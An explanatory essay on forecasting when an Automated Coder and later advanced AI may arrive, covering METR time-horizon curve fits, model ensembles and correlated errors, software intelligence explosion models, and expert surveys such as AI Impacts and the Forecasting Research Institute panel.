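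Neither score is a strong test of the trend's shape. If one of an AI model's results is left out, the remaining results still largely determine its estimated ability, whichever curve relates ability to release date. A stronger test would hide every result from the newest AI models and check how well each curve predicts them.

The curves nevertheless give very different dates for when AI will have a 50% chance of completing much longer tasks. The longer target, a 125-year task, is one possible requirement for an Automated Coder.

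| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | none |

The linear and quadratic curves give dates that are 10 months apart at one month and 31 months apart at 125 years. A forecaster who fitted only the linear curve would report an interval that excludes the central dates of both accelerating curves. That interval would reflect uncertainty in the slope but not in the curve's shape.

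*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and forecast that capabilities would level off in the near future. The S-curve had a smaller squared error than METR's exponential, but the paper concedes that this comparison is not rigorous, because the S-curve has more parameters. It also says the long-term forecast depends on whether one expects another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. Continued gains would count against an early plateau, but an S-curve with a higher ceiling could still fit them.

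### Why more of the same data settles little

The quadratic curve reaches a one-month horizon in November 2027, 10 months before the linear curve does. At the linear curve's doubling time of 4.3 months, that delay is 2.3 doublings, so the quadratic curve's horizon is five times as long as the linear curve's at that point. METR would be able to see a gap that large if it could measure month-long horizons. Before November 2027 the gap is smaller, and METR's factor-of-two error bars widen near the limits of the benchmark, which is also where the curves separate.

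Running more attempts on the existing tasks would mainly make estimates of past progress more precise, and the curves already agree about the past. Adding older AI models doesn't help much either. Kwa noted that METR's results go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the full period best. When the reanalysis included the older results, the scores moved closer together, to within about three points. All four smooth curves fit poorly around 2024, where the trend has a visible kink.

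Part of the apparent shape may come from how METR measures progress. The February reanalysis found little curvature in how difficulty rises with human time and kept a straight line, whereas Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, so the horizons of later AI models had to pass through that stretch. If their ability was improving at a constant rate, their horizons would have grown unusually fast there and then slowed down. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the overall exponential growth, but their result makes it risky to infer acceleration from a few consecutive AI models.

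Structural choices also affect the estimate of present capability. The reanalysis put horizons at 80% success at roughly a tenth of METR's values. A statistician who works with METR had got values about twice METR's from a similar model. He suspected that the difference came from tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated, which the reanalysis had included when calculating how much difficulty varies. The roughly twentyfold gap between his values and the reanalysis's is about 4.3 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the linear curve's speed.

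### The accelerating curve in AI 2027

The reanalysis also included a curve that reaches an infinite horizon on a particular date. The data barely changed the estimate of that date from the one set by the initial assumptions. A curve of this kind had been the main subject of a dispute the year before.

In June 2025, titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, published a long critique of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*. The model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than Automated Coder. Its two main forecasters gave about 40% weight to exponential growth in the time horizon and a similar weight to a "superexponential" curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together, however many there are, fit into a limited time:

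4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of its starting value or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. One reader lowered the starting horizon in the model's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds 36 doublings, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035. The original version also fixed the 10% figure in every run, although it was one of the inputs that affected the result most.

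titotal's broader objection was that the model considered too few curves. He fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The fits were almost indistinguishable, but by 2030 one horizon was infinite and the other was a few months. He then drew six curves that one could defend by choosing which data points to trust. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from within a year to never. Even the model's "exponential" option accelerated, because the simulation added a speed-up from AI's help with research. Run backwards, that speed-up implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had himself estimated 3–30%.

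Eli Lifland, one of the two forecasters, replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted several corrections, including that a widely shared graph didn't represent the model's typical output, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He disagreed that a forecast should leave out acceleration for lack of data. He thought going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably requires less additional skill than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, so doublings should get easier at long horizons. He agreed that the choice of formula was fairly arbitrary but found titotal's alternative less plausible. He also said that even without this kind of acceleration, the model gives more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

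Later results have ruled out the steepest curves. With one forecaster's central settings, the *AI 2027* curve reached a horizon of six weeks at 80% success in mid-2026. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol that June was 11.3 hours, even at the easier threshold of 50% success. Lifland's argument is strongest for task lengths that AI has not reached, so this result doesn't refute it, and no existing measurement supports it.

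titotal endorsed none of his six curves and recommended plans that work under all of them. That is reasonable advice where such plans exist. But anyone who has to say how likely the milestone is by 2030 must decide how much to believe each curve.

### Mixing the models

A multi-model ensemble combines forecasts from models with different structures. The usual way to combine them is a weighted mixture. If model i gives a probability Fᵢ(t) that the milestone arrives by date t, and the forecaster gives that model a weight wᵢ, then

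F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + …

with weights that add up to one. To simulate the mixture, one picks a model at random according to the weights, draws a date from that model, and repeats.

If model i has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, the mixture's mean μ is the weighted average of the μᵢ, and its variance is

Var(T) = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The first sum is the average variance within the models. The second is the variance between their means, which no single model's output contains.

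Suppose that two equally weighted models have means of 2029 and 2037 and standard deviations of 2 and 4 years. The mixture's mean is 2033. The average variance within the models is (4 + 16)/2 = 10, and each mean is 4 years from 2033, so the variance between them is 16. The total variance is 26, which gives a standard deviation of 5.1 years. The disagreement between the models accounts for 62% of that variance. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the 80% interval runs from 2027 to 2040.

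Averaging the two models' dates draw by draw would also give a mean of 2033, but a standard deviation of only 2.2 years. This would concentrate the forecast around a date that isn't especially likely under either model.

The same calculation works for the reanalysis of METR's data. With equal weights on the linear, quadratic and power-law curves, the 125-year horizon arrives on average around the start of 2031, with a standard deviation of 1.4 years. About three-fifths of the variance comes from the disagreement between the curves. Adding the saturating curve leaves the mixture with no finite mean or variance, because that curve almost never reaches the horizon. The mixture still has a median and a cumulative probability of arrival. With a quarter of the weight on each of the four curves, the probability levels off near 75%, and the median is almost a year later than with three.

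### Three ways to date an Automated Coder

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a mixture of this kind. Its model forecasts how fast effective compute will grow, but it also needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The group now makes that estimate in three ways.

One way uses the time horizon, as before. Another uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group extrapolates uplift minus 1 and assumes it grows roughly exponentially. In a simplified version, Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, so the forecast is May 2028.

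The remaining method uses revenue. The leading AI developer's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The group extrapolates that relationship and guesses how much revenue the leading company would have when it first achieves an Automated Coder. The group also uses its judgment to account for profit margins and the computing power a company uses to serve customers, since both affect revenue.

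Each forecaster gives the three methods their own weights, and the group favours the uplift method. The required uplift is less contentious than the required time horizon, and the forecast is less sensitive to it. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's central value, adds less than four months. The current uplift is harder to establish. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound is 1.04, which would lengthen the forecast from 21 months to 44. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026. Starting from 4 and using a doubling time of 3.5 months, based on those staff surveys, would put an Automated Coder nine months away. One reader objected that a speed-up among working engineers, however large, doesn't show that a company could do without them.

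All three methods gave similar dates. The group called this "somewhat encouraging" but stressed that it was still very uncertain. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods had agreed "independently", so he made his own forecast slightly more confident.

### How independent the methods are

The mixture formula doesn't justify extra confidence when models agree. If their means coincide, the variance between them is zero, and the mixture's variance falls only to the average variance within them. A lower variance requires treating the methods as separate measurements of the same date, whose errors partly cancel out.

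How much they cancel depends on the correlation ρ between the errors. If n forecasts each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Suppose that each of the three methods typically misses by 3 years. If their errors were independent, the average would typically miss by 1.7 years. With a correlation of 0.9, it would miss by 2.9 years, so the extra methods would add almost no accuracy. Methods with independent errors would also usually differ from each other by about 4 years, compared with little more than 1 year at a correlation of 0.9. Close agreement could mean that all three methods are more accurate than the group thinks, but shared mistakes would also produce it.

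The three methods are likely to share mistakes because the same people chose the inputs for all of them, knowing their own earlier forecasts. The group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its views. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the output of the simplified uplift model before setting his uplift inputs.

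The three methods also share most of their modeling. They differ in how they set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, but they use the same simulation to determine when a company will reach it. If computing power grows more slowly than the simulation assumes, all three dates will be too early. Two of the methods also draw on data from the same company, since Anthropic's staff surveys inform the uplift estimate and its sales inform the revenue estimate.

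The agreement between the three methods is some evidence that the AI Futures Project's beliefs about horizons, uplift and revenue are consistent with each other. The group had named uplift and revenue as possible alternatives in the discussion of its April update, before it had worked out how solid they were, so it did not pick them afterwards because their results agreed. The three requirements are also separate guesses that could easily have led to different dates. The agreement is much weaker evidence that the shared simulation is right. A stronger test would have people outside the group choose the inputs for each method without seeing the inputs for the other methods.

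Climate scientists have faced the same problem with far more models. Research centres borrow code from each other, sometimes a whole ocean or atmosphere component. Even when they write their own, they often use similar approximations for processes such as cloud formation. As a result, many climate models have errors in the same places. In 2011, Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler compared 24 climate models and estimated that together they provided only about as much information as eight independent models.

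By the formula above, averaging n forecasts with correlation ρ reduces error only as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 24 models are equivalent to about seven independent ones. At 0.8, three models are equivalent to 1.15, and adding more could never raise that above 1.25.

Some climate scientists therefore reduce a model's weight if it closely resembles others in the set. For AI timelines, that would mean treating the three methods as variants of one model. Kwa's simpler model has different equations, so it would deserve a separate weight. But it isn't fully independent, because he based his input values partly on other timeline models.

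### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are less neutral than they look because they depend on how forecasters list the models. Splitting one model into three versions triples its weight relative to each of the others. Weighting models by how well they fit past data doesn't help when they fit about equally well, as happens with METR's data. Forecasters then have to judge which assumptions are credible, and they can at least make those judgments explicit.

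Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combined five timeline models in a review that uses forecasts from 2022. Eight staff members rated how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. On average, they gave half the weight to Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates the computing power needed for transformative AI by comparison with the human brain and evolution. Its median was 2052. They gave 28% to Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model, which estimates the chance of success mainly from how long people have tried and failed to build such AI. Its estimate was only a 20% chance by 2100. The weighted mixture had a median of 2089 and an 80% interval from 2032 to 3022.

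Individual weights varied widely, with one person giving biological anchors 83% and another 14%. When applied to the same five models' published probabilities, the first person's weights imply a 41% chance of transformative AI by 2050, and the second's imply 16%. Epoch warned that its combined results were sensitive to the weights and even more so to the method of combining forecasts.

The staff did use some evidence in setting the weights. They gave little weight to a model based on simulating a human brain, partly because its projections of computing power had turned out wrong. The passage of time without the milestone is also evidence. In the example with means of 2029 and 2037, the earlier model gives a 69% chance of arrival before 2030 and the later one gives 4%. If 2030 begins without the milestone, Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier model's weight by 31% and the later model's by 96%,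 the probabilities they gave to this outcome, and rescales the weights to add up to one. The earlier model's weight falls from 50% to 24%.

Epoch interprets each weight as the probability that a model's assumptions hold. This works if exactly one of the models is right, but all five could be wrong, and weights that add up to one give that possibility zero probability. A forecaster could reserve, say, 20% for models that nobody has written down and give that share a very wide distribution. The existing models don't determine the size of that share or the width of its distribution.

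## Why takeoff speed is especially hard to bound

In a steady exponential trend, an error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date in proportion to the number of doublings still to come. Errors can grow much faster during a takeoff, because AI would be doing the research that sets its own rate of improvement. Better software gives a company more or better AI researchers, who improve the software again. Meanwhile, the easy improvements run out. The takeoff's speed depends on which effect is stronger.

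### More researchers and harder problems

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), illustrates this with a toy model. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

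Eth and Davidson describe the balance with a number r, the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Since twice as many AI researchers share that work, the doubling time is multiplied by 2^(1/r)/2. Each doubling is therefore faster than the last if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1.

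The same process can be written as an equation. Let S be the level of software, with computing power held fixed, and choose units in which S and its growth rate both start at 1:

S′/S = S^d, where d = 1 − 1/r

The time needed for n doublings is then

t = (1 − 2^(−nd)) / d

or n × ln 2 if d is zero.

| d | r | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 5.9 | 15 |
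| 0 | 1 | 6.9 | 28 |
| −0.05 | 0.95 | 8.3 | 60 |

The values of r in the table differ from 1 by only 5%. Over ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, the slowest case takes 1.4 times as long as the fastest. Over 40 doublings, it takes four times as long. If software initially doubles every month, 40 doublings take 22 months in the fastest case and more than seven years in the slowest. The sign of d determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. S becomes infinite at time 20 if d is 0.05, but has doubled only 20 times by then if d is −0.05.

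Real software can't improve forever, so d must eventually fall. The distance to that limit also matters. If software has only ten doublings left, the three cases hardly differ. Davidson and Thomas Houlden included this distance among the random inputs of their simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). They set its range by interviewing people about how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain, then had others review the guesses. In the discussion on LessWrong, one author agreed that the true uncertainty was far larger than the range they had sampled, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

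A takeoff can start fast even if it later slows down. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. The initial speed is also a guess. They think full automation of software research might cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two, but present this as speculation.

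### What the estimates of r look like

If software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. When both triple every year, r is 1.

Neither growth rate is well known. Eth and Davidson collected estimates of how long software efficiency takes to double: 9 to 16 months for image recognition, 4 to 6 months for translation, 4 months for the game of Go and 25 days for the video game Dota. For language models, Epoch AI estimated 8 months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14. For a given growth in research effort, the two ends of that interval imply values of r that differ by a factor of 2.8. These figures cover only efficiency, meaning the same performance for less computing power. Eth and Davidson think new capabilities, which are harder to measure, have mattered more.

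Judgment can change r by as much as the data do. In an earlier takeoff model, Davidson set r to 1.25, half of what the empirical evidence suggested. Kokotajlo thought 2.5 fitted the evidence better. With Davidson's value, d in the equation above is 0.2 and ten doublings take 3.8 time units. With Kokotajlo's, d is 0.6 and they take 1.6.

Economists have a longer record for other industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort. Epoch AI's 2024 survey of methods for estimating idea production, by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, also covers software, and its estimates imply that progress slows if research effort stays constant. Whether progress accelerates in a takeoff therefore depends on how much research effort the improved AI adds.

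Nine economists tried to measure that addition. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and chips. It occurs if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of software efficiency

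The return to research is the same ratio of growth rates as r. The toy model assumes that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, and the other two terms replace that assumption with something measurable.

They use 1 for the return to research, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the last term, the number of points the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The product is above 1 if each extra ECI point (the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8) raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

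There is almost no direct evidence on the middle term. Cunningham and colleagues note that Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold productivity uplift. That comes to ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point, which makes the product 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and research effort rises by less than engineers' productivity because labour is only one input. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be strengthening.

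This conclusion depends on the estimate of software progress used. The table changes only the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, using estimates cited in the paper, and keeps the paper's other values.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Required gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

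Ho's tenfold estimate from 2026 puts the threshold below 9%, so AI progress would already be self-sustaining if the engineers' reports were right. If the true uplift is only twofold, the top of the range METR found in a survey of technical workers, the gain is 4% per point, which is below the threshold in every row. The tenfold row may also exaggerate the return, because research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

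An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. The AI Futures Project cites Anthropic surveys in which reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. At 15 ECI points a year, that is a gain of 13% per point. But the second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's usual trend. The group's correction for this lowers the gain to about 7% per point. The surveys also had different respondents and averaging methods, so they don't show which side of the threshold AI is on.

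Two of the nine economists work at METR. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. It considered the effect of more capable AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and it could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Returns that change during takeoff

An accurate value of r for today might not hold for long. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that needs two processes, which at first use equal amounts of computing power. If AI researchers cut one process's use a thousandfold, total efficiency only about doubles, because the other process still uses as much as before. They call the result a growth spurt, and a forecaster who measured r during the spurt would expect an explosion.

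*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several prominent researchers think AI agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit, the improvements that are easiest to find. If they are right, early gains from automated research are weak evidence of how fast the remaining improvements will come.

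Past returns to software research may also have depended on growing computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been much faster for large AI models than for small ones. Some new algorithms may be of little use until a company has enough chips to run them. If so, software research with a fixed stock of chips could slow sooner than the historical value of r suggests. But companies may have looked for such algorithms because they expected to have more chips. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers could look instead for algorithms that don't need more of them.

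The need for experiments also makes takeoff speed uncertain. About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. Millions of AI researchers sharing the same chips would add little if research needs experiments and labour in nearly fixed proportions, but much more if they could make up for scarce experiments by choosing them better. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the nine economists, had earlier tried to estimate how well labour and experiments can replace each other, but their results were inconclusive.

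The calibration leaves out a feedback loop that works in the opposite direction. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. The economists set this loop aside partly because it is slower, but over several years it could sustain a takeoff after progress from software research alone had begun to slow.

### Davidson's ensemble and the AI Futures Model

Davidson built the earlier takeoff model at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and published it in 2023. He defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. His central guess was that the second needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. In the model, AI speeds up software and chip research as it automates more tasks, while companies spend more on development. This automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about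 2.5.

In *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI coded the model and summarized 10,000 Monte Carlo samples of its inputs. It also ran a second ensemble with more aggressive assumptions about the computing power needed to automate every task. Davidson then adjusted the results for things the model left out, such as sudden jumps in capability. His probabilities assume that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100.

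| Assumption | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central guess: training takes 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Training takes about 10³¹ operations | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Central guess, but counting AI research tasks only | 10% | 30% | 70% |

The bottom row describes the same technology but measures takeoff from when 20% of AI research tasks are automated, rather than 20% of all tasks. Davidson expected AI to automate research on itself before the rest of the economy, so takeoff measured this way would start sooner and last longer. He also warned that further arguments could easily change all these probabilities significantly.

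The AI Futures Model treats research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, as the main driver of a fast takeoff. Better taste alone accelerates a takeoff if AI's taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. The parameter r reflects the same balance, but the modellers have to estimate different quantities. When the group introduced the model, Kokotajlo said he trusted it less on takeoff speed than on timelines.

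Until August 2026, the simulation left out the time needed to retrain AI models with new algorithms. A better training method doesn't improve existing models, so a company has to train a new one to benefit from it. The group now simulates the leading company's training runs, which makes the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

The toy model shows why this affects the fastest cases most. In its explosive version, the first ten doublings take 7.5 months and all later ones together take less than two more weeks. If each doubling also needs a month of training, the first ten take 17.5 months and each later one takes at least a month. In the version that fizzles out, the tenth doubling alone takes more than six years, so a month of training makes almost no difference. The delay would matter less if companies could shorten their training runs or put several improvements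 into each one.

The model also omits AI's help with designing and making chips, and Halstead thinks including it would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. With an earlier version of the model, Lifland's inputs gave a 43% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years. He raised this to 60%, largely because the model left out hardware and economic automation. Halstead also said there might be other delays, like retraining, that the group hadn't thought of. Halstead and Lifland therefore adjust the simulated takeoff lengths by hand.

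### Drawing the date and the speed together

To forecast when TED-AI will arrive, forecasters have to add the length of takeoff to the date of Automated Coder. The two are related, so forecasters can't safely draw them from separate distributions.

Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, advanced AI is easy to build, so Automated Coder arrives in 2029 and takeoff lasts one year. In the other, it is hard to build, so Automated Coder arrives in 2035 and takeoff lasts five years. TED-AI then arrives in 2030 or 2040, with a 50% chance of each. If the forecaster instead draws Automated Coder's arrival date and the length of takeoff independently, TED-AI arrives in 2030, 2034, 2036 or 2040, with a 25% chance of each. The average is 2035 either way, but independent draws halve the chance of arrival in 2030 and the chance of arrival in 2040.

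In Davidson's table, lowering the training requirement brings full automation closer and also makes a short takeoff more likely. But if the difficulty of full automation stays fixed, widening the gap between partial and full automation makes takeoff longer. It also makes full automation arrive sooner, because AI starts helping with research earlier. In his model, narrowing this gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delayed full automation by three years. Whether early arrival goes with fast or slow takeoff therefore depends on which input is more uncertain.

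The simplest way to preserve these relationships is to take the date and the takeoff length from the same simulation run. Halstead did this in August 2026, when his own forecast for the arrival of Automated Coder differed from the model's. He reweighted the simulated histories until their arrival dates matched his forecast. In the two-world example, lowering the early world's weight from 50% to 30% also raises the average takeoff from 3 years to 3.8.

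### Substitutes for a past takeoff

Forecasters can't use past forecast errors to build error bars for takeoff, because no takeoff has happened. They would need many dated forecasts of takeoff length and the actual lengths to compare them with, and even the first takeoff would provide only one actual length.

Past accelerations in economic growth are one possible substitute. The Industrial Revolution shows that growth can speed up greatly and stay fast, so steady recent growth is not enough reason to dismiss a takeoff. Models like Davidson's also depend on economic history for evidence that more research effort produces more progress. When a reader objected that growth models of this type have little empirical support, Davidson replied that he knew of no better way to estimate progress from research investment. He had used wide ranges for the returns to research because the historical relationship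 might not hold.

People did the inventing in every earlier acceleration of economic growth, and the change took generations. Machines may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, without coming close to automating the rest. By analogy, AI could automate a large share of today's tasks long before it can do them all. Growth history also provides no forecast errors that could help bound takeoff speed, because nobody published dated forecasts of how fast the Industrial Revolution would go.

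Rates of improvement inside AI laboratories are closer to the takeoff process itself. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up, for example, directly measures the pace of partly automated research. Companies could repeat such measurements every few months, forecast the next result and record how far off the forecast was. Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would help most, including growth in algorithmic efficiency and how research spending is divided among staff, experiments and inference.

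A higher rate doesn't by itself show that d is positive, because the equation holds computing power and human labour fixed, while real companies are increasing both. If a company's rate of progress doubles while its chips and staff triple, d could still be negative.

Public projects such as the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, provide more detail. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster. METR interviewed two leading contributors and also asked an AI model to estimate the work involved. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, though METR considers the figure very uncertain. At that rate, the whole improvement took about 5,600 hours. Estimating r would also require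 knowing how much the hours per 1% had risen since the early improvements, which can't be determined from an average.

METR also gave six AI models the speedrun's already highly optimized code and up to $10,000 for computing, and they made only small contributions. This is evidence against a strong feedback loop among those models on this task. It is weaker evidence about a takeoff, because much more capable AI would do the research in a takeoff, and because the speedrun is one small training problem where a program can check every result within minutes.

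## Asking experts for probability distributions

Modellers fill gaps in their data with judgment. Kwa, for example, set many of his input ranges by asking around. Survey researchers instead skip the model and ask people directly for their probability distributions over arrival dates. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers this way four times since 2016.

### From three answers to a curve

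Nobody can state a probability for every possible date, so the usual procedure is to ask for a few points and fill in the rest:

1. Define the milestone and any conditions. AI Impacts says that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents judge only whether this is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it, and assume that no major disruption interrupts science.
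2. Ask for three points on the curve. In the fixed-probabilities format, the respondent says how many years it will take until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, the respondent gives the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the three points.
4. Read some new numbers off the curve and ask the respondent whether they look right. If they don't, the respondent changes the answers and the interviewer fits the curve again.

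*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that respondents to AI Impacts' survey type three numbers into text fields and never see the resulting curve. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a right-skewed curve with two adjustable parameters, which can match any two of the points exactly but usually not all three. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski found very poor fits for more than 15% of respondents, but replacing the gamma distribution with more flexible curves hardly changed the combined forecast.

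Checking the curves with respondents might have changed the answers much more. In the 2023 survey, the median answers in the fixed-probabilities format were 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve passes close to all three points, so we can compare it with the median answers of people who were given the fixed-years format.

| Years ahead | Chance of HLMI on the fitted curve | Median answer when asked directly |
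|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 82% | 50% |

Each respondent saw only one format, so nobody had to resolve the contradiction. An interviewer could tell a respondent "your answers imply a 23% chance within ten years" and find out which of the two numbers, if either, that person believed.

### What AI researchers answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents who had all recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues combined the answers by fitting a curve for each person and averaging the probabilities at each date. The averaged curve gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, the latter 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

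A smaller group of respondents forecast the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined curve reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for this milestone was more than 60 years later than the 50% date for machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or be close to it.

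Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour differ so much. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The labour question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and respondents also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further away. A third approach was to ask respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their field had covered while they worked in it. Extrapolating from their answers gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation.

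Adamczewski treats the two milestones as two wordings of one question. He pools the answers with equal weight, uses the median respondent instead of the average, and gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also found seven articles that cited the survey and reported either date. Six gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and one gave both.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 50% date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of all occupations. The gap between the two dates had narrowed to 56 years. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. All the responses predate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the survey does not measure how researchers reacted to the progress of 2025 and 2026.

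In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. If the probability rises steadily between those points, it reaches 50% more than two decades after HLMI. In the 2016 survey, the figures were 10% and 50%. Researchers' expectations about takeoff had changed little by 2023, although their date for HLMI had moved 14 years earlier.

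### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a standing panel of more than 300 experts (including AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers), about 60 superforecasters (people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. Because the same people answer repeatedly, a change in the forecast can't come simply from a change in who responded, as long as few people drop out. Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 answered both the first round in summer 2025 and the eighth in April and May 2026.

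In the eighth round, the milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists forecast whether more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and, if so, when. The median expert gave this an 80% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it about the same. Assuming that it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

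Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% removes the condition and makes the dates later. The chance is then 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall median is around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers.

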